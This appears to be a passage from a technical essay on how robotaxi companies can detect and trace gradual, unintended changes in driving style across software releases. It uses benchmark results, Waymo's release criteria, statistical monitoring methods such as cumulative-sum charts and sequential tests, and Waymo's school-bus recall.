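| PlanTF, adapters with restricted changes | 0.528 to 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, all weights | 0.823 to 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.823 to 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters with rehearsal | 0.823 to 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters with restricted changes | 0.823 to 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

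PlanTF with rehearsal passed 28 scenarios, down from 32 for the starting version. The net loss of four understates the change, because the new version failed nine of the 32 scenarios that the starting version had passed and gained five unrelated ones. Those gains don't help a passenger whose commute includes one of the nine lost scenarios.

A net figure can hide almost all such changes. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the team compared the planner's results on a group of scenarios just after training on it with its results on the same scenarios at the end of the sequence. The planner lost 116 passes and gained 117, so 233 results changed but the net gain was only one pass.

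Any retraining flips some results. When the team repeated a PlanTF method with different random numbers, the two planners disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. If each of the 14 flips in the rehearsal run were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time. So this run alone is weak evidence that rehearsal tends to make PlanTF worse. But the version that would go on the road still fails those nine scenarios.

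A small scenario set can also miss a drop in performance. Diffusion Planner with rehearsal scored slightly higher than its starting version on the 56 scenarios, but lower on an enlarged set of 630 (0.820 against 0.851). The team calculated that reliably detecting a gain of 0.05 would take 63 to 90 scenarios per group, depending on the planner, while the main test had eight per group.

Most of the damage to Diffusion Planner came from training its adapters on the "stationary" group without rehearsal or restrictions. This made its driving much worse in the other groups, regardless of where the "stationary" group came in the sequence. A later update largely repaired the damage, so an engineer who compared only the first and last versions would have seen little wrong. In a real service, however, passengers would have ridden in the damaged version before that repair.

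These results are weak evidence of how often a commercial update makes a robotaxi worse. The team had no fleet data, so it simulated a series of updates by dividing existing recordings into groups, which did not follow one another in time. It also trained the starting version of PlanTF itself, so no company had ever put that version in a car. The group names are imprecise, since in five of the seven groups fewer than 5% of the training samples carried the named label. Training on all the groups at once recovered much of the loss but still did not beat the starting version, which suggests that the training recipe caused part of the loss. The pass mark also does not cover driving style, so a planner could halve its following distance without losing any passes.

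### Testing the whole system after one part changes

When a release replaces the perception software but not the policy, testing the two separately may miss a problem. The experiments in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, by Li and colleagues (not the group behind *ContinualDrive*), show why.

The original perception model scored 0.593 for overlap between its map of the surroundings and the true one, where 1 is perfect. The replacement, which differed only in its random starting numbers, scored 0.586, so an engineer testing perception alone would have judged them equal. When the team connected the replacement to the original's decoder, which turns the internal signals into a map, the overlap fell to 0.203. The car's driving score also fell sharply with the same replacement.

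The hardest case in the study combined a perception model trained on recordings of real streets with an unchanged driving policy trained in a simulator. The car scored 34.76 out of 100 on a right turn into dense traffic. Retraining the policy from scratch raised the score only to 35.10, and adjusting the existing policy lowered it to 31.35. A small translation layer, which had also worked in the easier cases, aligned the signals between the perception model and the policy and raised the score to 89.88.

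No company would release the unaligned version, which completed less than half the route on average. The aligned version is a more realistic problem for a release team. The driving score does not cover style, and the team did not report gaps, headways or braking, so it is unclear whether the aligned version merges as the original did or much more boldly. The scenario set and the style measures therefore have to cover the complete system whenever any component changes, even if the policy's own code stays the same.

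### How small changes add up

Even a careful comparison with the previous version can miss a slow shift. Suppose a robotaxi goes first at 40 of every 100 four-way stops where another car arrives at the same moment. The company accepts a release if this figure is no more than 3% higher than in the previous version. Each release raises it by 2%, so each one passes. After ten releases the figure is 40 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 48.8, which is 22% above where it began, although nobody approved a change of that size.

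Comparing each release with a fixed reference version catches this early. The second release is already 4% above the reference, which breaks the 3% limit. If the company sets a looser limit of 10% for the total change, the fifth release breaks it.

The fixed reference also makes the shift easier to measure. In the same example, engineers would need about 30,000 simulated four-way stops for each version before a single 2% step was twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. For the accumulated 22%, about 250 would be enough. Both figures assume independent runs, and running the two versions on identical scenarios would usually reduce them. A team with a few thousand scenarios could compare every release with the last one and find nothing each time, yet miss a change that would be obvious in an occasional comparison with last year's version.

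The *ContinualDrive* results show how much a comparison depends on which earlier version is used as the reference. The final PlanTF models showed no detectable change from the versions that had just trained on each group, with an average difference of −0.007 in closed-loop score. But they scored 0.135 lower than the starting version, well outside the margin of error. Most of this loss appeared early in the sequence, whereas the loss in the robotaxi example built up evenly, but the first comparison would not have revealed it in either case.

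A reference version eventually needs replacing. It may not run on new sensors, it has no freeway record if the company added freeways later, and some of the differences between it and newer versions will be deliberate. A company can account for deliberate changes by recording how much extra assertiveness it approved and when. If the approved increases add up to 8% but the fleet's assertiveness has risen 22%, the company still has to explain the other 14 percentage points. Before retiring the old reference version, engineers can run it alongside its successor and record the difference, so that they can keep tracking the total change.

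### A model of a careful human as the yardstick

Engineers can also compare every release with a fixed model of a human driver, which does not go out of date when the company changes its software. Waymo has used a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which estimates when a sober, attentive person would respond to a threat. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a more detailed successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, which also models how the driver chooses a response and adapts it as the situation develops.

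*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a modelled driver that cannot measure distances and speeds directly, so it estimates them from how large another vehicle looks and how fast its image grows. The model then simulates several things the other vehicle might do next, initially assuming that people mostly follow the rules, for example by staying in their lane. Surprise builds up as events depart from these expectations. When it reaches a threshold, the model drops its current plan and searches for one that better balances avoiding a crash, keeping a safe margin, staying in the lane, holding its speed and not braking or steering harshly.

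The paper's preprint, published a year earlier (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front one brakes hard. The modelled driver in the rear car takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. The rear car therefore starts to slow 1.4 seconds after the front one.

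The researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to match human data on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car drifting across the centre line. They then tried the same settings on a third, a car turning into the driver's path at a junction. The model matched people well but not exactly. When the oncoming car intruded only slightly, the model typically steered at least half a second later than human participants.

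In one version of that conflict, with the oncoming car heading straight at the driver, most human participants crashed, and so did the model in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans cut its crash rate to 51.6%. The "careful human" therefore depends partly on the model's settings, so engineers have to keep those fixed too. If someone improves the model between releases, the robotaxi's advantage over it will shrink even though the car drives as before.

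Measuring how far each release outperforms a human model is also more useful than checking only whether it does. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with the NIEON human model in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that the Waymo entered, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON reduced it by 84%. If a later release reduced the risk by only 88%, it would still beat NIEON, but its lead would have shrunk from nine percentage points to four. Engineers would notice this only if they tracked the lead from release to release.

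For measuring driving style, these models are limited mainly by what they cover. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. ReD would show a slow decline in that ability, but not a growing tendency to go first at four-way stops if this created no danger. Waymo suggests that the approach could extend to everyday interactions between road users, but this is only a possibility so far. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise criticises older careful-driver models for concentrating on safety rather than ride quality, and proposes learning a broader model from a large set of human driving. Until such a model exists, a company that wants to detect a gradual build-up of assertiveness has to rely mainly on comparisons with its own old versions.

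### Waymo's twelve criteria

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies its published release criteria before deploying "safety-relevant software updates", moving into new areas or introducing a new vehicle platform. *Safe to Deploy* does not explain whether an update meant only to change driving style counts as safety-relevant. The table summarises the criteria from Favarò and colleagues. None of the criteria mentions driving style, so the last column is a judgement, based on their wording, about which changes in style each could detect.

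| Criterion | What reviewers examine | Change in style it could register |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse | None directly |
| Cybersecurity | Weak points and likely attacks | None |
| Verification and validation | Tests attached to each written requirement | Any that a requirement covers |
| Collision avoidance testing | Crashes in conflicts that others start, compared with a reference such as NIEON | Slower or weaker evasive action |
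| Predicted collision risk | Crash rates by severity, compared with humans and earlier releases | Any that changes the predicted crash rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | More timid driving |
| Rules of the road | Results on traffic-law scenarios, and rates of violations | Bolder driving that breaks a rule |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Close passes, if they count as notable |
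| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury | Bolder driving in those situations |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each serious bug | Any that someone reports as a bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour | Unintended changes that carry a risk of harm |
| Field safety | Hazards that appear once the cars are in service | Any that leads to a safety concern |

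Under the criteria, a car that waits too long can fail on impeded progress even if nobody was in danger, while a bolder car fails only if it breaks a rule, raises the predicted risk or causes an event that reviewers notice. Within those limits, repeated reviews could gradually favour more assertive driving without anyone choosing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happens at Waymo.

Specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to the safety board. They weigh the criteria together, and none automatically outranks the rest, although single events have blocked whole deployments.

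Measures of driving style would fit most naturally among the indicators that Waymo already compares between releases and collects for reviewers in a "hillclimbing report". Such comparisons can miss a change that builds up in small steps over ten releases, and Favarò and colleagues do not mention also comparing new releases with a fixed older version. New measures at Waymo often start as information for reviewers, and some later become part of the formal review. Measures of accepted gaps or passing clearance could be introduced in the same way.

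## Detecting a change in driving on the road

Unlike in a simulator, the weather, traffic and trips on the road differ every day, so a fleet's measurements change even when its driving policy stays the same. To detect behavioural drift, engineers have to remove the effect of changed conditions and then judge whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce.

### Separating the policy from the mix of roads

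A fleet's overall event rate R is an average over the kinds of road it uses, weighted by the driving done on each:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w is a road type's share of miles and r is the event rate on that road type. Suppose robotaxis brake hard 3 times per 1,000 miles on city streets and 0.5 times on freeways, and 80% of their miles are on streets. The overall rate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 per 1,000 miles. The table uses invented numbers to show two things that could happen next.

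| Situation | Rate on streets | Rate on freeways | Share of miles on streets | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 0.5 | 80% | 2.50 |
| Freeway driving stops, same policy | 3.0 | none | 100% | 3.00 |
| Policy brakes hard 15% more often, freeway driving grows | 3.45 | 0.575 | 65% | 2.44 |

The overall rate rises by a fifth when freeway driving stops, although the policy has not changed. In the last row, passengers get a rougher ride on both kinds of road, yet the overall rate falls. A manager who watched only the overall rate would investigate the first case and miss the rougher driving in the second.

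Time and place matter as well as road type. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) argues this for crash rates, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints the figures for human drivers. In the 50 most populous American urban areas, the fatal-crash rate is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. Between midnight and 4 a.m., crash rates are 2 to 5 times the general average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times at weekends. Rates also vary by city, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) found 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix.

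A company that extends its night service or opens in a new city can therefore expect its rates to change. Engineers can't simply apply the human ratios to robotaxis, because part of the night-time risk comes from drunk and tired driving, which robotaxis encounter only in other drivers. The fleet's own logs are a better source for the rate on each kind of road.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to published crash studies. Dividing crashes by miles driven is better than using a raw count, but a fair comparison also has to match geography, road type and operating conditions.

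### The freeway suspension of November 2026

Waymo's withdrawal from freeways on 11 November 2026 is a real example of the table's middle row. Any per-mile measure that differs between streets and freeways would have jumped then in the five markets that had offered freeway rides, even with the same software in every car. The jump may be smaller than in the invented example because Waymo describes its freeway mileage as limited, though its safety page does not give the share.

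Because freeway service had started, paused and returned, a chart of hard braking per mile over the previous twelve months would show several steps caused by changes in the road mix. The first step was probably gradual, since CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reported that only some riders had access at first.

Software changes close to the same dates make the steps harder to interpret. During the pause that began in May, Waymo was updating its software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that on 20 November, nine days after the latest suspension, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, and that the remedy was a software update. Comparing October with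 December would mix the effects of that update and of losing the freeways.

Comparing with cities that never had freeway rides can help show whether the road mix caused a change in driving. Kelety names Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver among the places where Waymo uses only city streets. If the same update reached every city, a change that appears everywhere suggests the software or the season as the cause, while a change confined to the five freeway markets suggests the road mix. This comparison works only if the update affects driving similarly in all of those cities.

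Street driving before the suspension may not be comparable with street driving after it, because trips that used to take the freeway now probably follow busy main roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet brakes hard 4 times per 1,000 miles on main roads and 2 times on side streets. With equal mileage on each, the overall street rate is 3.0. If the diverted trips raise the main roads' share of mileage to 60%, the rate becomes 3.2, and this 7% increase could be mistaken for a change in driving style.

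Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Those miles can't replace the missing driverless miles, because the specialists can intervene and the test cars may run different software.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

Engineers usually correct for a changing mix of driving by holding the mix fixed. They calculate the new rate for each road type, then average those rates using the old shares of miles. In the last row of the table, this gives 0.8 × 3.45 + 0.2 × 0.575 = 2.875 hard brakes per 1,000 miles. This is 15% above the original 2.5, which exactly matches the change in the policy that the raw rate did not show.

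In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) used this calculation to compare Waymo with human drivers. They divided three counties into cells averaging about 1.27 square kilometres, worked out the human crash rate in each, and averaged those rates, weighted by where Waymo's cars had driven. The adjustment raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, it ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase. Location alone can therefore shift a crash rate by more than many of the driving changes an engineer would want to detect.

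Chen and colleagues could adjust for the time of day only in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016, because the public mileage data for the other counties had no hourly breakdown. A robotaxi company comparing its own releases can divide the miles by hour, street, weather and traffic at once, because its cars record when and where they drive.

However, narrow categories contain few events. Suppose that the fixed mix has 10% of its miles in rain and that the fleet drives only 500 rainy miles in a dry month (invented numbers). Each hard brake in the rain then adds 0.2 per 1,000 miles to the reweighted rate. Having five such events instead of one would be unremarkable, but it would raise the overall rate by 0.8, almost a third of the usual 2.5. Engineers can merge narrow categories with similar ones or report the uncertainty they add.

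Reweighting also fails when a category of driving disappears. After 11 November there was no new driverless freeway rate to include in the weighted sum, and using the old rate would assume that freeway driving had not changed, which is what the comparison is meant to test. A fair comparison covers only the kinds of driving present in both periods. Chen and colleagues similarly left out cells without human mileage data, but those cells held only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles.

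Engineers should adjust only for conditions that the policy does not control, such as the weather and the time of day. The policy partly determines speed, so if a new version drives faster and brakes harder as a result, comparing the two versions at equal speeds could hide the change.

### Old and new versions side by side

A staged release allows a cleaner comparison, because for a few days or weeks some cars run the new version while others still run the old one. Both groups meet the same storms, roadworks and holiday traffic, so the effects of these shared conditions largely cancel out. Unlike with reweighting, engineers don't have to list every condition that affects driving.

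The cancellation depends on how the company chooses the cars. If every car with the new version comes from one depot, the comparison also picks up the effects of driving in that depot's neighbourhood. The company should choose which cars get the update at random, separately for each city and vehicle model. The software that assigns trips should ignore the version. If the company keeps the new version off certain roads at first, engineers should leave those roads out of the results for both groups.

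In an invented example, the new version drives a quarter of the fleet's miles, and the whole fleet brakes hard 400 times in two weeks. If the versions drove alike, about 100 of those events would involve the new one. Chance would typically move that number by √(400 × ¼ × ¾), or about 9. A count of 120 would be more than twice that far above 100, and chance alone would produce a count at least that high between one and two times in 100. With that count, the new version would have braked hard 29% more often per mile than the old one.

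Side-by-side comparison can miss part of a change when both groups of cars influence the same traffic. If bolder cars lead local drivers to stop cutting in, cars with the old version benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. The comparison also ends when the rollout is complete. A company could keep a few cars on an older version as a lasting reference, but not if the update fixes a safety defect, since those cars would still have it.

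### How much driving it takes

Detecting a change requires recording enough events, so it takes far more miles for rare events than for common ones. The calculation is short if engineers know the old rate precisely. For example, they might want an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% rise and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Let n be the number of events that the old rate would produce over the miles driven. If events occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is √n. A 5% false-alarm rate puts the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above n. After a 20% rise, the expected count is 1.2n and its standard deviation is √(1.2n). The count will pass the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold lies 0.842 of those standard deviations below 1.2n:

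n + 1.645√n = 1.2n − 0.842√(1.2n)

Subtracting n from both sides, dividing by √n and rearranging gives 0.2√n = 1.645 + 0.842 × √1.2 = 2.567. So √n is about 12.8 and n is about 165. The engineers expect 165 events at the old rate and 198 at the new one, and they raise the alarm if they count more than 186.

Recording 165 hard brakes takes 66,000 miles of driving at a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 miles, but 165 million miles if the event happens only once per million miles. The table shows the mileage needed to detect increases of other sizes, and includes two crash rates reported by Waymo, 0.67 injury crashes and 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles.

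| Rise to detect | Expected events | Miles, hard braking (invented rate) | Miles, injury crashes | Miles, airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 256,000 | 955 million | 2.2 billion |
| 20% | 165 | 66,000 | 246 million | 569 million |
| 50% | 30 | 12,000 | 45 million | 103 million |

We can estimate how long these distances would take to drive from Waymo's published mileage. Its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. That is 50.7 million miles in a quarter, or about 557,000 a day. At that pace, detecting a 20% rise in injury crashes would take almost 15 months, and detecting a 20% rise in airbag crashes would take nearly three years. Waymo would have replaced the software release many times by then.

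Waymo pools the crash results from all of its driverless miles instead of reporting them by release. It says that analysing smaller portions would reduce statistical power. The published crash rates therefore can't be used to compare one release with the next.

Minor crashes accumulate faster. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 reported Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026, or about 59 a month. At that rate the fleet would reach 165 crashes in under three months. But a rise in reported crashes might be weak evidence of a change in how the robotaxi drives, because 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour and the total includes crashes that other people caused.

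Engineers can detect a change much sooner with measures of driving style. At the invented rate of hard braking, Waymo's whole fleet would cover the required 66,000 miles in about three hours, and a first group with 1% of the fleet's mileage would need about 12 days. Some measures need even less driving because every encounter provides a measurement. If following headways have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, engineers need about 56 separate following episodes to detect a drop of 0.1 seconds in the average. Readings taken moments apart behind the same car are nearly identical, so they count as one episode.

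These figures are minimums. Hard brakes tend to cluster, for example when a stadium empties, which makes counts vary more than the formula assumes. If the variance is twice the average, engineers need twice as many events, or 330. They also rarely know the old rate exactly. In a side-by-side test with equal mileage, each version needs about 340 expected events, or 136,000 miles in the braking example. If the old version drives nine times as many miles as the new one, the new version needs only about 74,000 miles.

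A large fleet can provide enough data to detect changes too small to matter. At the invented braking rate, two days of Waymo's driving would be enough to detect a 5% rise that perhaps no passenger would notice. A company therefore has to decide in advance how large a change matters, as it should for tests before release.

An event that should almost never happen is worth investigating after a single occurrence, long before any such total is reached. The California regulator acted after three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on 5 November. Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already reported more than a dozen incursions in June. But engineers should be careful when they turn a cluster like the one in November into a rate. Three cars that meet the same closure within hours may fail for the same reason, so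 their failures are closer to one observation than to three.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

The sample-size formula assumes that engineers look at the data once, at the end. In practice they look every day, and each look is another chance for a false alarm.

Suppose the cars with a new version normally produce 10 hard brakes a day, and engineers raise an alarm on any day with 16 or more. (These numbers, and those in the next two examples, are invented.) Chance alone produces such a day about 5% of the time. Over 30 days of unchanged driving, the probability of at least one false alarm is 78%.

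Testing running totals instead of daily counts only partly helps, because each day's total contains all of the previous days. With a standard 5% test for a change in either direction, checking at 20 evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 25%, and a false alarm is eventually certain if the team never stops checking.

The daily limit of 16 also often misses moderate changes. If the true rate rises from 10 to 12 a day, only about 16% of days reach the limit. The evidence is spread over many days with slightly high counts.

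### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories have long used a chart that adds up such small excesses. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes each day according to that day's count x:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

The score rises when the count exceeds k and falls when it doesn't, but never goes below zero. Engineers raise an alarm when S passes a limit h. The choice of k depends on the normal rate and on the rate they fear. For a normal 10 events a day and a feared 15, the best value is

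k = (15 − 10) / ln(15/10) ≈ 12.3

The formula compares how likely the day's count, x, is at an average rate of 15 a day with how likely it is at 10. For Poisson counts, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is x ln(1.5) − 5. Dividing by ln(1.5) gives the daily step in the score, x − 12.3. At the ordinary rate of 10, the score falls by an average of 2.3 a day, so it stays near zero. At the feared rate of 15, it rises by an average of about 2.7 a day.

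The table follows the chart through a rise that begins on day 5, with h set at 15.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard brakes | 9 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Score S | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 15.9 |

The chart raises the alarm on day 11, although no day reached the simple daily check's limit of 16. At a true rate of 15 a day, the chart takes about six days on average to raise the alarm, but false alarms are rare. The average wait for a false alarm is provably at least 1.5ʰ days, which is about 438 days when h is 15, compared with about 20 days for the simple daily check.

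The chart works best for the size of change it was designed to detect. At 12 hard brakes a day, the score above would still tend to fall, since 12 is less than 12.3. To catch a rise to 12, engineers would set k at about 11.0 and need an h of about 33 for the same guarantee against false alarms. The average delay would then be about a month. They can run both charts together, one for large sudden changes and one for small persistent ones, but this would produce some additional false alarms.

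The expected number of events also has to be adjusted for the amount and type of driving. If the fleet drives half its usual miles one day, both the normal count and the higher count that the test is meant to detect halve, and so does k. If stopping freeway driving raises the normal rate by 20%, k should rise from 12.3 to 14.8. Leaving k unchanged would make a false alarm much more likely, and the engineers might blame the latest release.

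Engineers should also not update the normal rate automatically from last month's data, because a slow increase would then raise the standard along with the measurement. Comparing each release only with the previous one has the same problem. Engineers can avoid it by keeping the rates of a fixed reference version and changing only the mix of driving to which they apply those rates.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

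The cumulative-sum chart will eventually give a false alarm. Some sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever giving one, no matter how often someone checks the results. These tests suit a new software release because the comparison has a clear starting date.

One such test starts with a score of 1. Each day, engineers multiply the score by the probability of that day's count under the rate they fear, divided by its probability under the normal rate. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Engineers who raise an alarm at 20 can therefore check the score as often as they like without pushing the total risk of a false alarm above that limit.

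If the normal rate is 10 events a day and the feared rate is 15, a release that causes 15 would raise the score to 20 in about three days. The test is much slower if the change comes late, because 30 ordinary days would typically reduce the score to less than a trillionth, and it would then need about 29 days at the higher rate to reach 20. The cumulative-sum chart, which cannot fall below zero, would detect the change in about six days. A company could use the sequential test for the first weeks of a release and the chart for open-ended monitoring afterwards.

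The same method works when nobody knows the normal rate, provided that both versions are on the road. If they drive equal miles and brake hard equally often, each hard brake is as likely to come from one version as from the other. A 50% higher rate in the new version would make the split 60 to 40. Engineers multiply the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 whenever the new version brakes hard and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 whenever the old one does. If the 60 to 40 split is real, the score typically reaches 20 after about 150 hard brakes in total. Heavy rain does not bias the result, because it makes both versions brake hard more often without changing the split.

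### Comparing whole distributions

To count events, engineers must first define them, for example by choosing the deceleration at which braking counts as "hard". They can also compare all the recorded values of a measure, which may reveal a change that event counts would miss wherever the limit was set.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distributions of headways on the old and new versions. For every possible headway, engineers calculate the share of headways below it on each version. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

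In the invented example earlier, headways average 1.8 seconds on both versions, but their standard deviation grows from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds. Comparing the averages shows no difference, whereas D is about 0.10. With 400 separate following episodes per version, this value is close to the usual 5% threshold, so engineers would want somewhat more data to be confident of detecting the change.

The largest differences occur at headways of about 1.4 and 2.2 seconds, which are ordinary following distances. At the danger limit of 0.9 seconds, the difference is only about 0.02, even though headways below that limit became 17 times as common. The test is weak where safety matters most, so engineers still have to count the extreme cases separately.

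The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the old values would have to move to produce the new distribution. It is easier to interpret because it is in the measure's own units. In the headway example it is 0.12 seconds, and a product manager can more easily judge whether that matters than whether a D of 0.10 does.

Engineers can't detect a change in how two measures relate from either number. For example, a car might usually leave more room in rain than in dry weather, and a new version might leave the same room in both, equal to the average of the old two. Engineers who look at headways and weather separately may see little difference. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for such relationships by measuring how far a combination of values lies from the average combination, relative to how the values usually vary together. A short headway in heavy rain can therefore stand out even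 if each is common on its own.

For all of these distances, very large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. With 100,000 episodes per version, a D of only 0.006 is significant by the usual test. A limit on the distance itself is more useful than a limit on its statistical significance.

### Five hundred measures at once

A company that tracks ten measures of driving style in five cities, under ten combinations of road and weather, has 500 numbers to watch. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the team will receive five false alarms a day on average. After a week or two, the team will probably stop taking the alarms seriously, including the real ones.

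The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the measures. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1% a day, each measure can have only a 0.002% chance. This reduces sensitivity, since detecting a 20% rise then takes about 630 expected events per measure, compared with about 265 when each measure has a 1% chance.

Engineers can also limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the measures by how surprising their results are and applies a less strict limit further down the list. To keep the expected share of false alarms at 10%, the limit on a result's probability under unchanged driving is 0.02% for the most surprising of the 500 results, 0.04% for the second, and so on. The team accepts every result down to the last one that meets its limit. This method suits a list of results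 for engineers to investigate, where a few false leads do little harm.

Requiring an alarm on two consecutive days takes even less effort. If days are independent, it cuts false alarms from five a day to one every 20 days. But they often aren't, because a storm or a road closure can last a week and set off alarms on dozens of related measures. Comparing against a group of cars on the old version helps, because these events will usually set off their alarms too.

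One sensible approach is to choose a handful of main measures before the release, such as accepted gaps, passing clearance and hard braking, and allot them most of the permitted risk of a false alarm. If a main measure changes, the hundreds of narrower measures can help to locate the change.

### A drift alarm tested in Stuttgart

Published experiments with drift alarms on vehicles are scarce, and the most relevant recent one did not measure driving. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test at the University of Stuttgart with four small driverless vehicles that park themselves on request. Seven programs on a central server coordinated the parking, and the team recorded each program's use of processor time and memory once a second.

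The system ran three tests on those readings. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative-sum chart, checked for a lasting change in the average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had an alarm limit of 0.15 on its D statistic. The third test used the Mahalanobis distance to count unusual combinations of readings. The system raised an alarm only when all three tests indicated a change, because the team preferred a short delay to frequent false alarms.

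The team then installed a real update, which included a change to how the server scheduled its work. Processor use by the program that manages parking spaces became much more erratic, and the alarm came about ten minutes after the update. That is fast, but the readings arrived every second and the change was obvious on a graph. A robotaxi meets a comparable four-way stop far less often than once a second, so the result is weak evidence of how soon a similar system would detect a change in driving style.

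The published figures also do not match the stated alarm rule. The share of unusual combinations had to at least double and rise by at least 0.5. It rose from 0.41 to 0.60, which meets neither condition, yet Weiß and colleagues report that all three tests exceeded their limits. The share of 0.41 before the update is also strange, since the method should have classed only about 1% of normal readings as unusual. The value of D before the update was 0.1475, just under its limit. The experiment covered one update on one system, so it does not show how many false alarms there would be over months.

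Requiring all three tests to agree would be risky when monitoring driving style. In the headway example, the average stays the same and D is only about 0.10, so neither the Page–Hinkley test nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would raise an alarm at these settings, and the dangerously short headways would go unnoticed. A robotaxi company might do better to investigate when any one test raises an alarm and require agreement only before halting a rollout.

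The experiment's more useful result for robotaxis is that the update made the monitoring software less accurate. Weiß and colleagues had also trained a system to recognise faults in the parking programs. The update changed what normal readings looked like, so the system's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of faults it finds, fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining on a mixture of 60% new and 40% old data raised the score to 0.65 on the new readings and kept it at 0.69 on the old ones.

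A company that trains a monitor to spot odd driving would probably face the same problem after a major release. Retraining the monitor on the new version's driving would restore its accuracy, but it would then treat that driving as normal. If the new version follows other cars too closely, the retrained monitor may no longer flag it. Before retraining, engineers should therefore compare the new version with the fixed reference and decide which differences to accept.

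## Tracing an unintended change to its cause and repairing it

An alarm from a monitoring system means that some behaviour has probably changed, but engineers still have to find the cause and fix it. The fullest public record of that work concerns how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses. Waymo had to explain the defect to a regulator, so the record includes dates and a mechanism, which companies normally keep private. It also includes evidence that the first repair did not end the problem.

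### How an old feature began to cause illegal passes

An American school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver folds the arm back. Some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too early.

In recall report 25E084, which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the company traced this to two pieces of software. One was an existing feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other was new. The release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Together they produced the following sequence:

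1. The car slows or stops for a school bus with its red lights flashing.
2. While the car waits, the software predicts what the vehicles around it are about to do.
3. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculates that the car is in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The older feature then makes the car move off, past a bus whose stop arm is still out.

Waymo did not publish the faulty predictions. The software may have predicted that the bus would pull away soon, which would make a waiting car look like an obstacle.

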